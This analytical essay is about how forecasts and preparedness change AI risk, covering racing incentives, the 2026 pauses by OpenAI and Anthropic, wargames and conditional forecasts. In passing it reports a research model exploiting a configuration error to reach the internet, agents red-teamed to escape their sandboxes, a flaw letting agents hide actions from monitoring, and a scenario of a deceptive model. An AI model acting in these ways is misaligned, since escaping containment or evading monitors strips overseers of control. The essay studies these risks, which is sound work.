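Suppose a forecasting group publishes its estimate, p, of the chance that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a hospital network in the coming year. The higher the figure, the more hospitals install urgent fixes and the more closely developers watch their customers' accounts. If the group forecasts 0%, nobody reacts and the chance is 40%. Each percentage point in the forecast then lowers the chance by half a point, so the true probability is

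q = 0.40 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 40% therefore produces a true probability of 20%, and a forecast of 20% produces one of 30%. A forecast p matches the probability it produces only when p = 0.40 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.40 ÷ 1.5, or about 27%.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast of human behaviour can often allow for people's reaction to it, if the forecaster knows how they will react. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, and both stay within fixed limits, at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it. For an AI shock, though, the forecaster would have to know that the reaction is 0.5 and not 0.1 or 2, and there are few past cases to learn that from.

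Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it in 2020. They studied software whose predictions affect the people it describes. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank can then retrain the model on the new results. Perdomo and colleagues found that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reaction to the predictions is weak enough.

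In the hospital forecast, the strength of the reaction determines whether repeated publishing leads to the consistent figure. If the group starts at 40% and publishes the resulting probability each time, its forecasts run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5%, each half as far from the consistent figure as the last. If each point in the forecast instead lowers the chance by one and a half points, the consistent forecast is 16%, but the group won't reach it this way. A forecast of 40% frightens people into removing the danger completely, so the group publishes 0%. People then relax, and the chance returns to 40%.

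Scoring forecasters on their accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In the original example, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 32.5%, which produces a true probability of about 24%. The group scores better by exaggerating slightly, because this makes the attack less likely and rare events are easier to forecast. Here the exaggeration happens to reduce harm, but a forecaster with the same incentive could play down a danger if doing so made the outcome more certain.

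A successful warning can also look like a bad forecast. If the group publishes 40% every year for ten years, readers will expect about four attacks, but if hospitals respond to each warning by installing fixes, there will be two on average. Readers who overlook the hospitals' response will conclude that the group exaggerates. If hospitals then stop installing fixes when warned, the chance of an attack goes back up. The group could avoid this by publishing two figures, such as 40% if hospitals do nothing more and 20% if they install urgent fixes within a week. Only one of these can be checked in any given year, but fewer attacks after hospitals act will not seem to refute the warning.

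### When preparation makes a shock more likely

Suppose a shock would cause a loss of $10 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A preparedness programme that cuts the loss from a shock by 40% lowers the expected loss to $600 million a year. But a board that knows the company has a good crisis team may approve a larger training run, and a ministry with backup systems may drop its objection to a release. If this added confidence speeds up development enough to raise the annual chance of a shock to 16.7%, the expected loss returns to $1 billion. At 20% it is $1.2 billion, plus the cost of the programme.

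More generally, a programme that prevents a share r of the loss stops helping once the hazard rises from h to h ÷ (1 − r). If the hazard starts at 10%, a programme that prevents 20% of the loss no longer helps above 12.5%, while one that prevents 80% still helps at any hazard below 50%. The most dangerous programme may be a weak one that people believe is strong. If a developer accepts a hazard of 16.7% because it thinks its programme prevents 40% of the loss, but the programme prevents only 10%, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year.

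This calculation leaves out the benefits of going faster. If faster development were worth an extra $500 million a year, society as a whole would still gain at a hazard of 20%. But the patients in the attacked hospitals might get little of that money.

Competition can produce the same effect even if nobody becomes overconfident. In another invented example, two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. A developer that races alone takes $10 billion of business from the other. Each developer that races also adds an expected loss from shocks, and both developers bear that loss in full. The table shows one developer's result, in billions of dollars.

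| Loss added by each racer | This developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hold back | 0 | −22 |
| 12 | Race | −2 | −24 |
| 7.2 | Hold back | 0 | −17.2 |
| 7.2 | Race | 2.8 | −14.4 |

When each side that races adds $12 billion to each side's losses, both do better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither races and neither loses anything. If preparation cuts the added loss by 40%, to $7.2 billion, racing becomes the better choice for each side, again regardless of the other. Both then race, and each ends up $14.4 billion worse off than before the preparation.

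Researchers at RAND have studied more elaborate versions of this choice. In one model, incentives favour faster development until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The developers in the table also hold back only when the shared danger is large enough and they both know it.

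The best-known evidence for this kind of reaction comes from driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, enough to cancel out its effect on deaths. Later research has mostly found a smaller reaction, and seat belts do save lives. But developers may react more strongly than drivers did, because drivers who crash get hurt themselves, while developers can leave much of the loss to other people.

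Faster development might not increase every kind of danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating the development of AGI could enhance strategic stability between powerful states. Hospitals would still have reason to worry, because criminal gangs would also get more capable models sooner.

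### How preparation could slow or steady development

Preparation can also give a developer reasons to slow down. An exercise may show that nobody could stop a training run at night, or a red team may escape from a test environment that the company thought was secure. If a company has already decided who may pause a run and on what evidence, it can also pause more easily than one that has to argue about this during a crisis. It can turn those decisions into a promise by making an if-then commitment.

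A government that can absorb shocks may also worry less about being second to build advanced AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares competition over AI to a sprint to build the technology, followed by a marathon of putting it to use, in which a country gains the benefits and suffers the accidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected, however good their safety devices are. A country that handles such accidents well could therefore overtake one that got the technology first.

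Suppose the leading country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses 40% of it to accidents, misuse and disruption. A second country starts two years later with the same annual gains but loses only 15%. The leader keeps $60 billion a year and the follower $85 billion, so the follower's total catches up a little less than seven years after the leader started. A government that believed these figures would have less reason to cut corners to be first.

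The argument fails if being first brings a lasting advantage, for example if the leader can use its AI to stop anyone from catching up. Jackson also envisions frequent accidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe. A country can learn from many small accidents, but it may not get a second chance after a pandemic. Resilience that makes second place tolerable also makes an accident more tolerable, which caused the problem in the table. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a government fears its rival or the technology more.

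### The pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 showed that developers can change their own pace. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

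In this case better defences allowed training to restart, so preparation did speed up development compared with a longer pause. This differs from the 16.7% example because OpenAI returned to work it had already planned, and there is no sign in the episode that it went faster than it would have without the security work. Some of that work also helped outsiders. The agents' attacks led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, and Brotli's developers then released corrected versions.

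OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready. The reviewers METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

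Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development months before it paused some of its own work. In February it dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. In the summer it stopped its cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to hold back capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

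The February condition makes some sense. If the leading developer delays a dangerous capability by six weeks and its nearest competitor is four weeks behind, the competitor will have the capability first, and the world gains four weeks to prepare. If the lead is three months, the world gains all six. But if every developer waits for a comfortable lead before pausing, none will pause when the race is close, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

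On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could better detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, six weeks of progress would increase it by about a quarter.

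Neither the delay nor the essays show that Anthropic is slowing down overall. METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

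METR acknowledged that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. The study ended in late October, so it couldn't measure the effect of a delay that began in November, and it gives little evidence of whether Amodei's September essay changed anything. It does show why a delay of fixed length means giving up more progress as development speeds up. If progress is twice as fast as a year earlier, a developer that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks then.

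### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November proposal deals with this. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which then help build theirs. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

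The rule would limit how many generations a year can each help build the next. However fast research became, the limit would be about four with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14 days. For a developer that now needs four months to build each generation, a 14-day wait would add little, but if AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would more than double the time between generations. A waiting period therefore slows development most when a shock from self-improvement is most likely, without anyone having to forecast when that will be. Developers might respond by making larger jumps between generations, and they would have an incentive to classify capability research as safety work.

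Freedom Bunker also reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil. He argues that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, whose own aims Amodei hardly discusses, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut out newcomers. His first point applies to any trigger that an agency controls. The second applies less easily to a rule that covers only frontier models, since most newcomers would not be subject to it until they caught up.

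Other developers had not stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race, whatever good example it sets on safety. In response to this kind of criticism, Amodei says that when recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in it. Both effects may be real, since a rival could copy the safety practice and also speed up. The net effect on the hazard rate would depend on how much each change affected it.

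### Games in which players build AI

A game lets AI developers replay a year to find out what would have happened if one of them had held back. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players act as governments and AI companies building increasingly powerful AI. They spend limited resources on actions, some of them secret, and dice help decide which succeed. In one game with teams for the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, the player in charge of China, who had played before, began by putting a large share of the country's resources into secret actions.

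The facilitators had overseen 43 games by July 2024, when an independent party interviewed them about what they had seen. Races between teams often made the situation less stable, even before anyone had built transformative AI. Teams reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cyber theft mattered a great deal, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

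TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

The Americans' decision is evidence of how players behave, at least those 12, but the moderator supplied the link between the export ban and the invasion. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says that the project's simulations validate growing alarm about runaway competition. That claim is too strong, because a game that rewards players for building powerful AI before their rivals will produce races, just as RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario produced requests for faster attribution. The players also had no shareholders or voters to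 answer to. The conclusions rest on the recollections of facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

The agreements are better evidence, because players made them despite strong reasons to compete. Organisers could also use the game to test whether preparation backfires. They could give half the groups a measure that cuts the loss from accidents by 40%, give the others nothing, and compare how quickly the groups develop AI and how often they end in disaster. With 20 groups on each side, a large effect should be visible. The test would only show the effect on players, who lose nothing in a fictional blackout, but it would provide more evidence than anyone has now.

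RAND's game Tsunami focuses more on what happens as countries adopt AGI. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) says the game's designers wanted to explore how national leaders would make decisions under economic, military and cultural pressures while integrating AGI into their societies. This makes the game useful for studying endogenous risk after a model exists. A leader who has won the race still decides how fast to put AGI in charge of power stations or weapons, and a country that adopts it too quickly may suffer a shock that a slower one avoids. As with Intelligence Rising, the designers had to decide what AGI could do before the players could react to it.

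### AI 2027 and the self-fulfilling race

A written scenario may influence more people than a game. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models. When researchers find signs that a later model is deceiving them, the story splits into two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, they slow down, regain control and still stay ahead of China.

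Saffron Huang, an AI researcher, objected that the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable. An official might remember the stolen model and the Chinese rival but forget the ending in which everyone dies. Even from the better ending, he may conclude that America can slow down only because it is ahead.

The authors replied that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them. They said they did not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They also invited people to write different scenarios and offered prizes for the best, hoping to start a debate about how to reach a better outcome.

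That answers a charge about their intentions, but a scenario can encourage racing regardless of intent. It is also hard to tell from events who was right, because a self-fulfilling forecast looks accurate. Suppose the chance of an all-out race is 0.10 + 0.75p, where p is the probability of a race in the forecast that officials read. A forecast of 80% produces a 70% chance, and a forecast of 20% produces a 25% chance. Both forecasts would look fairly accurate, although the first made a race almost three times as likely as the second did.

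Such large effects from a single scenario seem unlikely. Developers were competing for money, staff and customers well before April 2025, and *AI 2027* also warned many readers about a danger they might prefer to avoid. But a smaller effect is plausible. In the transport workshops of Phadnis and colleagues, experts came to favour an investment more if it did well in their assigned scenario. Researchers could test *AI 2027* similarly by giving some officials the racing ending, others the slower one and others neither, then asking how much they would spend on speeding up AI and on talks with China. Until somebody does this, a ministry that uses a race scenario would be wise to give the same officials one that explains in equal detail how rivals manage to hold back.

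### Forecasts that depend on a policy

The chance of a shock depends on what developers and governments do, so separate probabilities for different policies may be more useful than a single one. These conditional forecasts give the probability of an event if a stated condition is met. For example, a government could ask for the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack before the end of 2028 if Congress requires a 90-day waiting period by the end of 2027, and the chance if it doesn't.

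The difference between these two figures may not be the effect of the policy. Suppose a developer always pauses in years when it sees alarming signs, and only then. In those years, pausing lowers the chance of a shock from 30% to 15%. In quiet years, the chance is 5%. A perfectly accurate forecaster will then put the chance of a shock at 15% if the developer pauses and 5% if it doesn't. An official who compares these figures may conclude that pausing triples the risk, even though each pause halves it.

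The same could happen with the waiting period, since Congress may be more likely to pass the law after something has gone wrong. Forecasters can reduce the problem by describing the situation more fully, for example by estimating the chance of a shock with and without a pause in a year when testers have found a specified ability. Both figures then refer to the same danger. They could also ask about a policy whose adoption depends on something unrelated to the danger, such as a court's ruling on whether an agency has the power to impose it.

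These forecasts are also difficult to score. If Congress passes the law, nobody can check what would have happened without it, so even a forecaster who was wildly wrong about that goes unpenalised. Governments can avoid this problem for small policies by choosing at random. A ministry could decide by lottery which hospitals get backup systems first and ask forecasters beforehand how the two groups will do. No government will decide by lottery whether to slow down AI, so readers of forecasts about pauses will still have to trust the forecasters' reasoning to some extent.

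### When developers write the scenarios

Developers know more than anyone about their models, and governments often have to rely on them for scenarios. Developers also have a stake in the results. A scenario in which a foreign power steals the best American model supports stricter controls on that power. One in which a careless rival causes a disaster suggests that the careful company should stay ahead. Even a terrifying scenario about a company's own model partly advertises how capable the model is.

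These conflicts of interest don't make the scenarios false, and some are subtler than advertising. Amodei argues in his November essay that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that good choices can make those risks very small. This is an optimistic version of the idea of endogenous risk. The thezvi commentary points out that Anthropic has to believe it, because its strategy of building powerful AI carefully makes sense only if careful builders can make it safe enough. A company with that belief will tend to write scenarios in which better safeguards solve the problem, and may not write one in which the only good option was to build nothing.

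Outside access helps, but the developer usually decides how much outsiders may publish. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and allowed it to reach its own conclusions, then redacted much of the report on what was driving the speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive, and they could show other companies how to go faster. The second is a reasonable safety argument, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

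A government can commission scenarios from several groups with different interests and ask each to state who pays for its work. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. The government could also require every developer to write at least one scenario in which the developer's own speed causes the shock. If a developer's scenarios always imply that it should carry on with its present plans, someone else should write the next one.

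Governments have conflicts of interest too. A ministry that has funded a national AI company may prefer scenarios in which the attacker uses another developer's model.

### Exercises between rivals

Competitors could also rehearse together. Participants at the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures listed joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises alongside crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write the proceedings. Such measures date from the Cold War, when rival states invited observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. Shoker and colleagues think it helps that these measures are usually voluntary and can start small, because a company or state may agree to an exercise long before it would sign a treaty. They also think rivals can cooperate on security without sharing research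 that would make their models more capable.

In the table of two developers, once the loss added by each racer has fallen to $7.2 billion, both would do better if neither raced than if both did, but each could gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. Such an agreement is unlikely to last unless each can tell when the other has broken it, and a joint exercise could help them work out how to do that. In a hypothetical exercise, two companies and their governments sit in separate rooms. The first company discovers that its new model can attack power stations, and announces that it has stopped training. The second company's players have to decide whether to believe this. An hour later, they hear a rumour that the first company has just rented a large data centre. If they respond by starting a new training run, the first company's players learn that announcing a halt without proof may not persuade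 a competitor to hold back.

The companies could use fictional models so that nobody reveals a real weakness or launch date. They would need legal advice, because competition authorities may object when rivals agree on how fast to release products, and having a regulator in the room would help. Each side might also misread the other, as Schelling would have expected, but a misunderstanding about a fictional data centre would do little harm.

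The players most need to find out what evidence would persuade them that a rival had really paused. It might be electricity use, a list of running jobs, or the word of an evaluator with access to both companies. METR has already worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the second company's players say they would have believed only METR, the two companies can arrange that access for METR before either has to announce a pause.
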